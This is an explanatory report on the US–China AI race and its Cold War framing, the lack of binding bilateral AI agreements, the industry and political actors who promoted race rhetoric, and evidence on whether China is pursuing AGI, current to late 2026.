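# The US–China AI race framed as a Cold War, and the absence of binding rules between the two powers

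## The two powers, the race and what counts as a binding rule

"The US–China AI race" is a common name for the competition between the United States and China to lead in artificial intelligence. Race framing describes AI development as a contest that one of the two countries wins and the other loses. American leaders in particular often also use the language of the Cold War, the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union from the late 1940s to 1991. Before Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026, the news agency AFP wrote that officials and analysts describe the future as "a world shaped by one superpower's AI or the other's" (*AI looms large ahead of Xi, Trump summit*, Digital Journal, 2026). The two governments have also discussed guardrails, which are any rules, promises or channels intended to limit the dangers of AI, whether or not they have legal force.

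The United States and China produce far more advanced AI models than any other country. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, lists 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea, the next highest. The research organisation Epoch AI selects these models by hand, so the counts are not exhaustive. The United States hosts 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, while China leads in AI publications, citations and patent grants. Lynch (2026), in *Inside the AI Index*, put the American lead in model performance at only 2.7% in March 2026, though both countries have released stronger models since. The gap in private investment appears much larger, with $285.9 billion invested in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China. Lynch cautions that this comparison probably understates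 Chinese spending, because Beijing also channels money through state investment funds.

### Basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model can be at the frontier one year and well behind it the next. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, describes a 2026 executive order that created a class of "covered frontier models" for voluntary national security oversight, with no licence or advance clearance required.

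Compute is the processing power that specialised chips supply to train and run AI models. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 and now equals the capacity of 17.1 million H100s, which are widely used chips from the American company Nvidia. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Because chips are physical objects from few suppliers, they are a natural target for export controls, which are laws that ban the sale of a technology to certain countries or users, or require a licence for it.

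Training produces a model's parameters, or weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its developer cannot withdraw copies that have been downloaded. Some licences forbid commercial use, while others set no limits. Releasing the weights does not make a model fully open, because the developer may still withhold the training code. Developers withheld that code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 and made it open source for only 4. That year, developers most often kept the weights on their own servers and let outside software send requests to the model.

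Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. Neither has an agreed test, so informed people can disagree about whether a given system qualifies or how near either is.

### "Super Intelligence" and superintelligence

Since September 2026 the Trump administration has used nearly the same word, "super intelligence" (SI), as its official name for all AI. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, called this an attempt to rebrand AI "with an existing term of art". The US and China agreed to refer to AI as SI and to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to a White House fact sheet on the Trump–Xi summit, released on September 25 and reported by Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. On September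 29 Trump signed the order that imposed the name on American agencies, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026).

Under that order, federal agencies must write SI instead of AI in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The executive branch "will not acknowledge" the older term in such settings, according to the text quoted in Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026). Existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording, as the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) explained. The legal definition is also unchanged for now, so SI means what federal law already called AI, a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. That covers spam filters as well as frontier models. Only Congress can enact a new legal definition. *Trump orders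 US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Trump had given the White House science adviser 60 days to draft one, which put the deadline at November 28.

The administration argues that current systems far exceed what people imagined when the term "artificial intelligence" came into use. Others have declined to adopt the new term. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reported that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had ordered state agencies to keep using "AI". Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would reserve "SI" for models that meet or come close to the older, higher standard for superintelligence. Giella also found both terms on the websites of the State and Energy departments.

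The overlap can mislead readers. Less than a week before the order, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence, which Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described as a line against "one type of AI". Someone who knew only the administration's vocabulary could take it for a ban on all AI. A US–China "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is, in the official American meaning, about AI in general, but someone who knew only the other meaning could assume it was about machines that surpass humans.

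### Three claims inside the word "race"

People who speak of an AI race may mean that the two countries compete in AI, that both are trying to reach AGI first, or that whoever reaches it first will gain a lasting advantage. These claims need different evidence, and people can switch between them without noticing. In November 2025, for example, Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a federal programme for AI in science, with an order declaring that America "is in a race for global technology dominance" (Ballotpedia, *Executive Order: Launching the Genesis Mission*). That phrase doesn't specify whether dominance would come from AGI or whether it would last.

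Competition is the easiest of these to establish. American and Chinese companies offer rival models, and both governments back their own industries. But countries can compete without aiming for the same end point, just as Boeing and Airbus have competed for sales for half a century without either expecting a final victory. A government might want AI mainly for its factories, hospitals and armed forces, and judge success by productivity or exports. Lynch notes that China leads in patent output and industrial robot installations. Such leads matter a good deal economically, but they can shift from year to year, and the competition has no set end.

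Even if both countries really are trying to build AGI, the second might get there only months after the first and have much the same powers. It could learn from published research, hire people who knew how the leader did it, or steal the leader's model weights. It could also use distillation, training one model on the outputs of another to copy some of its abilities. American and Chinese models have traded places at the top of performance rankings several times since early 2025, according to Lynch, and in February 2025 the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 briefly matched the best American one. Leads have been short so far, but this is only modest evidence about what would happen after AGI, because AGI might change how fast a leader can move.

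The strongest argument for a lasting victory starts from the possibility that AGI could do AI research. A developer with a lead of a few months could then set huge numbers of copies to work on the next model. That model would do the research better still, and the process could repeat (researchers call it recursive self-improvement). A gap of months could widen into a gap in ability that the rival never closes. The leader might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. For this to happen, progress must not stall for lack of chips or electricity or because experiments are slow, the rival must fail to copy or disrupt the work in time, and the leader must stay in control of what it has built. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, whom Giella quotes, finds it "hard to imagine" humanity controlling "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". If he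 is right, the first country to reach that point might not win.

The claim that whoever builds AGI first would gain a lasting advantage is about the technology, and it might also hold without a race, for example if only American companies were pursuing AGI. Ordinary competition is a reason to fund research and help exporters. But accepting a serious risk of catastrophe to save a few months makes sense only if those months decide something very large and hard to reverse. People who sincerely believe those months are that decisive have good reason to fear delay.

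### What "Cold War" adds

Two countries can compete fiercely over a technology without a cold war, as the United States and Japan did over semiconductors in the 1980s while they were military allies. The Cold War comparison adds the idea that the world is divided into two blocs. Supply arrangements such as Pax Silica, a State Department initiative to strengthen the global AI supply chain, then start to look like alliances, and middle powers (other countries with influence over AI) seem to face a choice of camps. The comparison also makes the contest ideological, on the view that a political system spreads along with the technology it produces.

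The military side of the Cold War comparison has two parts, an arms build-up and deterrence. In the build-up, chips and models take the place of warheads. A build-up can feed a security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make others feel less safe, so they respond in kind. Under deterrence, each side holds back from attack because it expects retaliation it could not bear.

Deterrence fits awkwardly with the image of a race, because a race ends when somebody wins and deterrence is a standoff that both sides hope to survive. The Cold War comparison also brings in ideas of restraint, such as hotlines and arms control. In September 2026, Washington and Beijing agreed to set up an incident channel, a standing line for telling each other about dangerous AI events. Berkowitz noted that some had likened it to the Cold War's "red telephone". People can therefore use the Cold War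 comparison to argue either for beating China or for negotiating with it.

### What makes an agreement binding

A binding agreement creates obligations under international law. The main rules are in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which defines a treaty as a written agreement between states, governed by international law, whatever its title. A treaty binds only states that consent to be bound. They may consent by signing, by exchanging documents or by ratifying, which means formally confirming a text after signature; the parties choose the method. Once a treaty is in force, the parties must carry it out in good faith. China joined the convention in 1997. The United States signed it in 1970 and never ratified it, but accepts many of its provisions as customary law.

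A document with a modest title can still be binding if the states consented to be bound by it. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that the signed minutes of a meeting between the foreign ministers of Bahrain and Qatar were a binding agreement. Diplomats who want to avoid this write "intend" instead of the "shall" used in treaties, and leave out clauses on ratification and entry into force.

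Joint statements and summit declarations are usually political texts of this kind, so a government that ignores one may lose credibility but has broken no treaty. A fact sheet is weaker still, since it is one government's account of what both agreed. Berkowitz pointed out that the September announcement left unclear which incidents would require using the new channel and what each side would have to tell the other. A duty that vague would be hard to break even in a treaty. Company pledges fall outside treaty law because companies are not states. A government can turn them into domestic law, but it can also repeal that law without asking the other power.

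In the United States, the president can ratify a treaty only after two-thirds of the senators present approve it. Presidents far more often use executive agreements, which avoid that vote and are based on an earlier treaty, an act of Congress or the president's own constitutional powers. These agreements bind the country under international law as fully as treaties do. They can be more fragile at home, because Congress may refuse to pass the laws needed to carry them out and a later president may find it easier to withdraw.

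In China, the State Council, the country's cabinet, concludes agreements with other governments. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which acts for the legislature between its full sessions, decides whether to ratify treaties and important agreements. Under a 1990 law, these include political treaties and agreements that conflict with existing Chinese law, while the State Council can approve many lesser agreements itself. The Communist Party controls both bodies, so ratification of an AI treaty the leadership wanted would be far less uncertain than in the US Senate.

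Legal force does not guarantee compliance. The United States rejected a binding 1986 judgment of the International Court of Justice in a case Nicaragua had brought over American support for rebels there. China rejected a binding arbitral ruling on the South China Sea in 2016, and no court could compel either country to comply. Yet both countries have written banking rules based on the Basel standards, an international set of capital requirements with no legal force, because their regulators saw reasons to adopt them. Whether a promise on AI would hold depends at least as much on each side's interest in keeping it and on verification, the means of checking that the other side is complying, as on its legal form. Binding form still makes a commitment more precise and harder to abandon quietly. A non-binding political text is quicker to conclude, which matters when the technology changes within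 months.

As of early December 2026, the United States and China have agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up an incident channel, but no binding agreement between them limits frontier models.

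## Where the race story came from and who spread it

American politicians were describing AI as a contest with China well before ChatGPT, but the goal has changed since. In 2016 and 2017 they spoke of leadership in a broad field of technology. By 2024 many people in Washington meant a race to AGI. In 2025 the Trump administration began to measure victory by how much of the world runs on American chips and models. The people who warned about China usually also asked for something, often public money or lighter regulation.

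The most detailed account of who promoted the story is *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. It traces the story from 2017 onwards through newspaper advertisements, industry white papers and congressional hearings, and examines the policies the story helped to promote. It finds that technology companies, investors and defence contractors used the threat of China to argue for export controls, military partnerships and less regulation. Liu drew on this research for *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer.

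This method is good at establishing who said what and when, but it can't show what officials would have decided without the lobbying, or how typical the chosen examples are. Liu accepts that some promoters are "true believers with legitimate concerns". Ó hÉigeartaigh came to the subject with a settled view, having warned with Cave in *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018) that race rhetoric could encourage corner-cutting on safety and raise the risk of conflict. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a literature review, instead attributes the framing largely to state actors and policy commentators who see AI as vital to national security.

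The article also declares a funding tie. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the main funder of Transformer, which Hashim edits. It also supports the Tarbell Center, where Liu is a resident journalist, and funded RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), two research institutions that Liu names among those that shaped the Biden administration's China strategy. Liu criticises that strategy despite these ties.

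### China's 2017 plan and the first American warnings

Senator Ted Cruz opened a hearing in autumn 2016 by warning against "ceding leadership" in AI to "China, Russia and other foreign governments", according to Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* (2026). China was then one rival among several, but it became the main one after July 2017, when its State Council published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The State Council called AI a new focus of international competition. It wanted China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion at the time).

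Americans quickly noticed the Chinese plan. The defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS published a sponsored article in The Atlantic that presented AI as a contest at least as consequential as the space race. That November Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, told a national security conference that the American lead would last about five years before China caught up "extremely quickly". He cited the plan and complained that the United States was failing to invest, according to Techyes' *Eric Schmidt says America needs to ‘get its act together’* (2017). The plan's 2030 goal is still "a fixture of practically every Congressional briefing" on Chinese AI, according to Lin's *Forged in a Knife Fight* (2026).

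In April 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, used competition with China to argue against strict regulation. Senators had called him to testify after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He told them that Chinese internet companies were "a real strategic and competitive threat", and that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". In the same answer he accepted that companies should get special consent before using the technology on people, so he was arguing for light rules. A press photograph of his notes from that day showed a prepared reply to calls to break up Facebook, which said that a break-up would strengthen Chinese companies.

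Opponents repeated the argument whenever Congress considered new rules. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, found that they used it against a federal data protection law, a 2022 package of antitrust reforms and an AI accountability bill.

### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. Schmidt chaired it, and its 15 members included executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. In its final report, in March 2021, the commission warned that the United States would probably lose its AI leadership to China within a decade if it did not act. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* quotes this warning as a declaration of an arms race. The commissioners asked the government for more research funding, a fivefold rise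 in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the military and commercial AI providers, and tighter export controls on chip-making equipment. Closer military ties promised business for the members' companies, though what a cloud provider would gain from the export controls is less clear.

Defence contractors made similar requests. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares data for training models, told a House Armed Services subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Wang presumably meant government spending, because private investment was far larger in the United States. Alex Karp of Palantir, a data analysis company with large military contracts, said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia would. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale won a $249 million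 defence contract in 2022, and Transformer puts Palantir's contracts at up to $10 billion.

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how a general worry in 2021 and 2022 about the misuse of advanced AI became a worry about China in particular and what it might do if it reached AGI first. In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed sweeping export controls on advanced chips. Several officials behind the controls had worked at CSET or for Schmidt's commission.

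### AGI becomes the finish line

Sam Altman of OpenAI told the AGI version of the race story early on. According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, he told American intelligence officials in 2017 that Beijing had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" that OpenAI had to match, and asked for billions of dollars of public money. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

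The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gave the companies a larger audience. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) found that most participants in a series of Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024 represented the technology industry. In 2024 Altman warned that if China took the lead, it would force companies to share user data and would develop new cyberweapons. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* countered that such rhetoric "creates a self-fulfilling prophecy of competition". Two widely read 2024 essays, by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also argued that democracies had to stay ahead.

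On November 18, 2024, Schmidt told a Harvard forum that the United States was already falling behind. The Harvard Crimson (2024) noted that this was a change from his earlier position. The next day the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, published its annual report. Its first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commissioners proposed multi-year government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and top priority in defence procurement for the supplies they needed. Commissioner Jacob Helberg was an adviser to Palantir's chief executive and a co-founder of the Hill & Valley Forum, an annual meeting of technology leaders and lawmakers. He later joined Trump's State Department. Congress did not set up the programme, but a year later Trump compared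 the Genesis Mission, the federal programme for AI in science, with the Manhattan Project.

### DeepSeek and the "AI War"

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025, the day of Trump's second inauguration. Wang attended the ceremony and the next day ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post that read, "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War." A QR code in the advertisement linked to a letter with a five-point plan. The letter was almost certainly not a response to R1, because it appeared several days before most Americans had heard of DeepSeek.

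Politicians drew different lessons from DeepSeek's R1, which had apparently cost much less than American models of similar ability. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, said people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment", after the 1957 Soviet satellite that shocked the United States, and urged more bipartisan work on AI. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said R1 proved that Trump was right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI. Trump had revoked it on the day DeepSeek released the model. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, used the Sputnik parallel to ask how real the race is.

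In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for the administration's AI Action Plan, warning of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" (quoted in Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). Google also wrote of a "global AI competition" in its submission, but its language in the quoted passages was less dramatic. By Transformer's count, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and in support of every proposal. The company wanted faster construction of data centres, more use of AI in government and freedom to train models on copyrighted material. It even presented its copyright dispute with authors and publishers as a matter of national security.

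The technology industry also funded political campaigns that invoked the race with China. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran television and Facebook advertisements about the race in 2025, and its chief executive warned that a patchwork of state laws would help China "surge ahead". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a political fund that has raised more than $100 million and opposes policies that it says would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Andreessen Horowitz had already paid for a website that made the same argument against California's safety bill, SB 1047.

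By 2026 race language was routine in Congress and was no longer tied to any one policy. Roll Call found Republicans using it to support coal power, faster building permits and looser environmental rules for mineral refineries. Democrats such as Gregory Meeks used it to attack the administration for letting some chips go to China. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, said that "the competition itself is real" but that people use the narrative "to unlock" policies that should be justified on their own merits. Even a Republican supporter, Representative Blake Moore, worried that the phrase had become commonplace and was replacing a strategy.

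The tone has also sharpened. In June 2026 Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called America the "superhero" and China the "supervillain" of the AI contest, according to *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), a news report that Senator Jim Banks' office republished. That week Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China getting ahead was America's "biggest risk" on AI.

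### How often people use race language

Researchers at CSET have counted race language in the press twice. One of these studies, *Mainframes*, searched more than 4,000 English-language articles published from 2012 to 2019 in Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs. It looked for the "competition frame", meaning any description of AI as a race between countries or companies, and classified why each writer or speaker had used it. The number of such articles grew, but their share of all AI coverage peaked in 2015, two years before China's plan. Among Americans who used the frame to press for a change of policy, most came from the technology sector, the Senate and the Defense Department. This supports part of what *When the Chips Are Down* found, with a more systematic method and some years earlier. Among foreign institutions, the French and Russian governments used the frame this way most often,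 though a search of English-language sources could easily miss Chinese ones.

*Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021) searched 7.9 million articles published by 325 American news sources between 2012 and 2020 and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. The competition frame was used 1,702 times, including 728 times in 2020, when it appeared in 1.3% of AI articles. It was the most common of the four frames studied, ahead of an economic gold rush, mass unemployment and killer robots. More than 95% of AI articles used none of the four.

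These numbers are a poor measure of talk about the United States and China in particular. The search looked for words such as "battle", "rivalry" or "arms race" within 20 characters of a mention of AI, so it also counted mentions of rivalry between companies. Three press-release services, PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, carried 509 of the 1,702 uses, or about 30%, and much of that was probably ordinary marketing. The counts also end before ChatGPT and DeepSeek, so they don't measure how far the language has spread since 2020.

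CSET is hard to class as either a promoter or a critic of the race story. Liu places it in the network behind the export controls, but its researchers wrote in *Mainframes* that the arms race narrative "obscures more than it reveals".

### How Chinese officials describe the contest

Chinese leaders also use competitive language, especially at home. In October 2018, Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, that China should seize the commanding heights in core AI technologies. They talk more about cooperation when addressing foreign audiences. In the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, Beijing opposed "drawing ideological lines" or forming exclusive groups to hold back other countries' AI. Premier Li Qiang warned in July 2025 that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S.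 Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) treats this diplomacy as part of the competition.

Official Chinese texts mention a decisive race to AGI much less often. In the party newspaper People's Daily, the country's main economic planning agency compared AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Translation can hide the difference because the usual Chinese term for AGI, as Transformer points out, is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and can suggest broad usefulness across industries rather than a single breakthrough.

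This difference matters for a much-quoted claim by Ó hÉigeartaigh, repeated in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), that the race narrative "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The claim concerns a race to lasting dominance through superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) argues at greater length that the stronger forms of the story come almost only from the West. Xi's words in 2018 don't contradict that argument, but they do rule out the broader claim that Americans invented the competition.

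The hostility between the two governments seems to have started on the American side. *The Construction of US-China Strategic Competition* (2026) used a language model to classify more than 100,000 American and Chinese documents from 2001 to 2025. Washington's language turned lastingly adversarial in March 2018 and Beijing's in May 2019. Confrontational American statements predicted a harder Chinese line, but Chinese nationalism and confidence in China's strength did not. The study covers relations in general, so tariffs and Taiwan may explain more of the pattern than AI does. The American statements also didn't necessarily cause the Chinese shift, since both governments may have been reacting to the same events.

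### Self-interest and sincerity

Many critics who point to the promoters' profits also question their honesty. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* (2026) calls the rhetoric "disingenuous". Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) calls the race "a convenient fiction that marshals money and minds". When Karp published a manifesto in 2026 saying that America's adversaries "will not pause" to debate military AI, Public Seminar (2026) pointed to the billions Palantir stood to gain.

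A financial interest gives people a reason to make a claim whether or not they believe it. Showing that they don't believe it requires further evidence, such as private remarks that contradict their public ones. The intelligence official's verdict on Altman is evidence of that kind, although it is one person's judgement. The case of Zuckerberg is less clear. He jogged through Tiananmen Square while courting Beijing two years before he warned senators about China, but he may have changed his mind about a government that kept blocking his product.

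Other evidence suggests that people who spread the race story believed it. Axios reporters who spoke privately with Biden's senior officials found them even blunter than in public, and convinced that every move on AI had to keep China from getting ahead. Those officials had no chips or models to sell. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund shortly after publishing the essay, and it reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly in energy companies, chips and data centres. He therefore profits if others accept his argument, but he would be unlikely to bet on it if he thought it was false.

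If a company would warn about China whether or not the threat were real, its warning is weak evidence, and the argument needs other support. People who don't run AI companies have also made the case. *How the US Could Lose the AI Arms Race to China* (Brands, 2025) argues that the country that leads in an era's key technologies tends to set that era's rules. In its *Comments to House Oversight Regarding AI and American Power* (2026), the think tank ITIF, whose donors include technology companies, told Congress that a Chinese victory would give Beijing economic leverage over the United States and probably better weapons. Palantir would profit if people accepted these arguments, but that doesn't make them weaker.

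Interests do seem to shape what people conclude from the race. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and wants tighter limits on chip sales to China. Nvidia sells the chips and says that America "wins" by "sharing our technologies with the world". Both say they want America to lead, and each favours the policy that suits its business. That gives listeners more reason to discount the companies' policy advice than their shared belief that the competition matters.

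Supporters of the race framing question motives too. In 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders shared a panel with two Chinese scientists and called for international cooperation on AI rules. The head of the American Edge Project said that Chinese propaganda was trying to stop Americans from building data centres and that Sanders was "walking right into it". The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026) suggested that Beijing was working through the senator. Beijing may well welcome American restraint, but that doesn't make Sanders insincere or the case for common rules wrong.

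## Whether China is running the same race

American companies profited from the race story, but it could still be true. China is certainly competing in AI, and several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI. There is much less evidence that the Chinese government is trying to build it first.

### What Beijing has asked for

Beijing's main AI policy is the AI+ initiative, which the State Council set out in August 2025 to spread AI through the economy. It follows Internet+, a 2015 programme that pushed existing industries online. The State Council wants smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach a "penetration rate" above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. Transformer found no mention of AGI or superintelligence in the initiative. Its most urgent aims are economic growth and relief from the country's demographic problems.

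China's 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026 and covering 2026 to 2030, mentions AGI. In it, the government promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence" without committing to a particular method. The language is cautious, but the previous plan, from 2021, had no such line.

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told Transformer that the Communist Party has long judged AI by how well it could serve the party's political, social and economic aims about five years ahead. In the Brookings Institution podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, calls China "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled" ("-pilled" is online slang for converted to a belief). He means that Chinese leaders consider AI transformative and want it in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices,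 much as they once wanted the internet there. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chan adds that limits on the industry push developers in the same direction as Beijing's priorities. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, similarly says that China has strong factories, plenty of industrial data and many mid-level engineers, but too few advanced chips and too little capital to bet everything on ever larger models.

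The Chinese government's actions are better evidence than its publications. A government that thought AGI was near and decisive would probably gather the country's scarce chips for one project. Beijing has made no concerted move to do so, and Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot and others are still training rival models. Beijing has also been reluctant to let these companies buy American chips, even when Washington offers them. In *Kimi and Xi*, an episode of the podcast ChinaTalk, host Jordan Schneider took this reluctance as a sign that officials expect slow progress, since they seem willing to wait for Chinese chips.

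Local governments provide much of the practical help that AI companies receive, such as offices and some compute. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July, says the party judges regional leaders on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation, and social stability. A robot factory helps an official meet those targets much sooner than a long-term investment in AGI.

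Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a 2026 book chapter, is the best-known statement of this case. It argues that the story of a race to lasting dominance is mostly American, and that this fiction is dangerous partly because it could come true. If Chinese leaders conclude that the United States is seeking permanent dominance through superintelligence, they may begin the sprint that Americans already fear.

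*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reaches much the same view and finds none of the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. It also cites a remark in Ó hÉigeartaigh's chapter that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. If that is why Beijing has held back, one startling model could change officials' minds within weeks.

### What the Chinese term for AGI means

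The usual Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean general-purpose AI, so an official who promotes it may only want AI that works across many industries. Chinese engineers use the same term for what Silicon Valley means by AGI, so it is rarely clear from the term alone which meaning a speaker intends.

"AGI" has also become a marketing word. Qian's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai whose joke is that it is "all about bubbles". Qian advises anyone asking how seriously China takes AGI to first define AGI and specify whom they mean by "China".

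Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese labs define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. Their definition is close to the usual American one, and the two sides differ more over what they expect to follow AGI. Many Americans in the field expect it to begin a new era, while Graham Webster of Stanford University sees no such "epic, messianic narrative" in most Chinese discussion.

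Some prominent Chinese scientists also disagree with American labs about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, both argue that AGI must be able to act in the physical world. Researchers who hold this view see spending on robots as spending on AGI, so outsiders who look only for giant language models could miss some of China's effort.

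China's foreign ministry said it "respects" Trump's switch from "AI" to "super intelligence", according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). The statement came a day after the White House published its account of the summit and was probably diplomatic courtesy, so it is no guide to China's ambitions.

### Evidence that China is racing, or soon will be

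Chinese companies provide the best evidence of a race to AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has long said the company's goal is AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further in September 2025, calling AGI only a starting point and superintelligence the final goal. In January 2026, leading figures from Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent spoke at AGI-Next, a summit in Beijing held by Zhipu and Tsinghua University, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026).

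Some of these companies now talk openly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". The blogger's impression is that Chinese companies believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence, though Wu's speech suggests that at least one of them believes in both.

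The Chinese state is also becoming more involved in AI labs. DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, and Graylin and colleagues report that its valuation depends partly on expected government support. Central and local governments are seeking shares in other start-ups. Some companies resist because state ownership can put off foreign customers.

People who believe China is racing also point to public money. In ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a 2025 debate between an imaginary "Believer" and "Skeptic", the Believer cites a decade of commitment from senior leaders and the country's "big funds". The third round of the national chip fund alone raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in 2024. The armed forces also want AI. A 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare" as "on the horizon". China would have reason to want its own chips and better weapons even if nobody there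 expected AGI, but if Beijing later decided to race for AGI, it would already have much of what it needed.

The evidence of secrecy around China's AI is mixed. In July 2026 Reuters and the Financial Times reported that Beijing was considering tighter export controls on advanced models, after officials had met technology companies about limiting foreign access to the most capable ones, including some not yet released. But lab leaders in Shanghai told Graylin's group that month that nobody in government was pressing them to stop releasing weights. The labs may not have known about the plans, officials may have disagreed, or the planned limits may have been narrow. China may also have classified models. In guidance from October 2025, its internet regulator told agencies to keep state secrets out of models that lack clearance for them, and Irene Zhang of ChinaTalk inferred that some models have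 it. Any large government would probably want such models, whether or not it was racing.

Official language changed most in November 2026, when *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Some Chinese readers take the phrase more loosely, as an "intelligence burst", and the article may reflect the journal's view rather than a change of policy. The article did not call for a slowdown, but it showed that a party journal was now discussing the process that might make a lead in AI decisive. Officials who take that possibility seriously could become more cautious, or more eager to reach an intelligence explosion first.

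### How far behind the best Chinese models are

In autumn 2026, published estimates of the gap between the best American and Chinese models ranged from about two to nine months. Zhang Yaqin, founding dean of an AI institute at Tsinghua University, put it at two to three months in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the state newspaper China Daily. Zhang estimated that before DeepSeek's breakthrough the gap had been two to three years. A September report by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months, citing American export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the causes.

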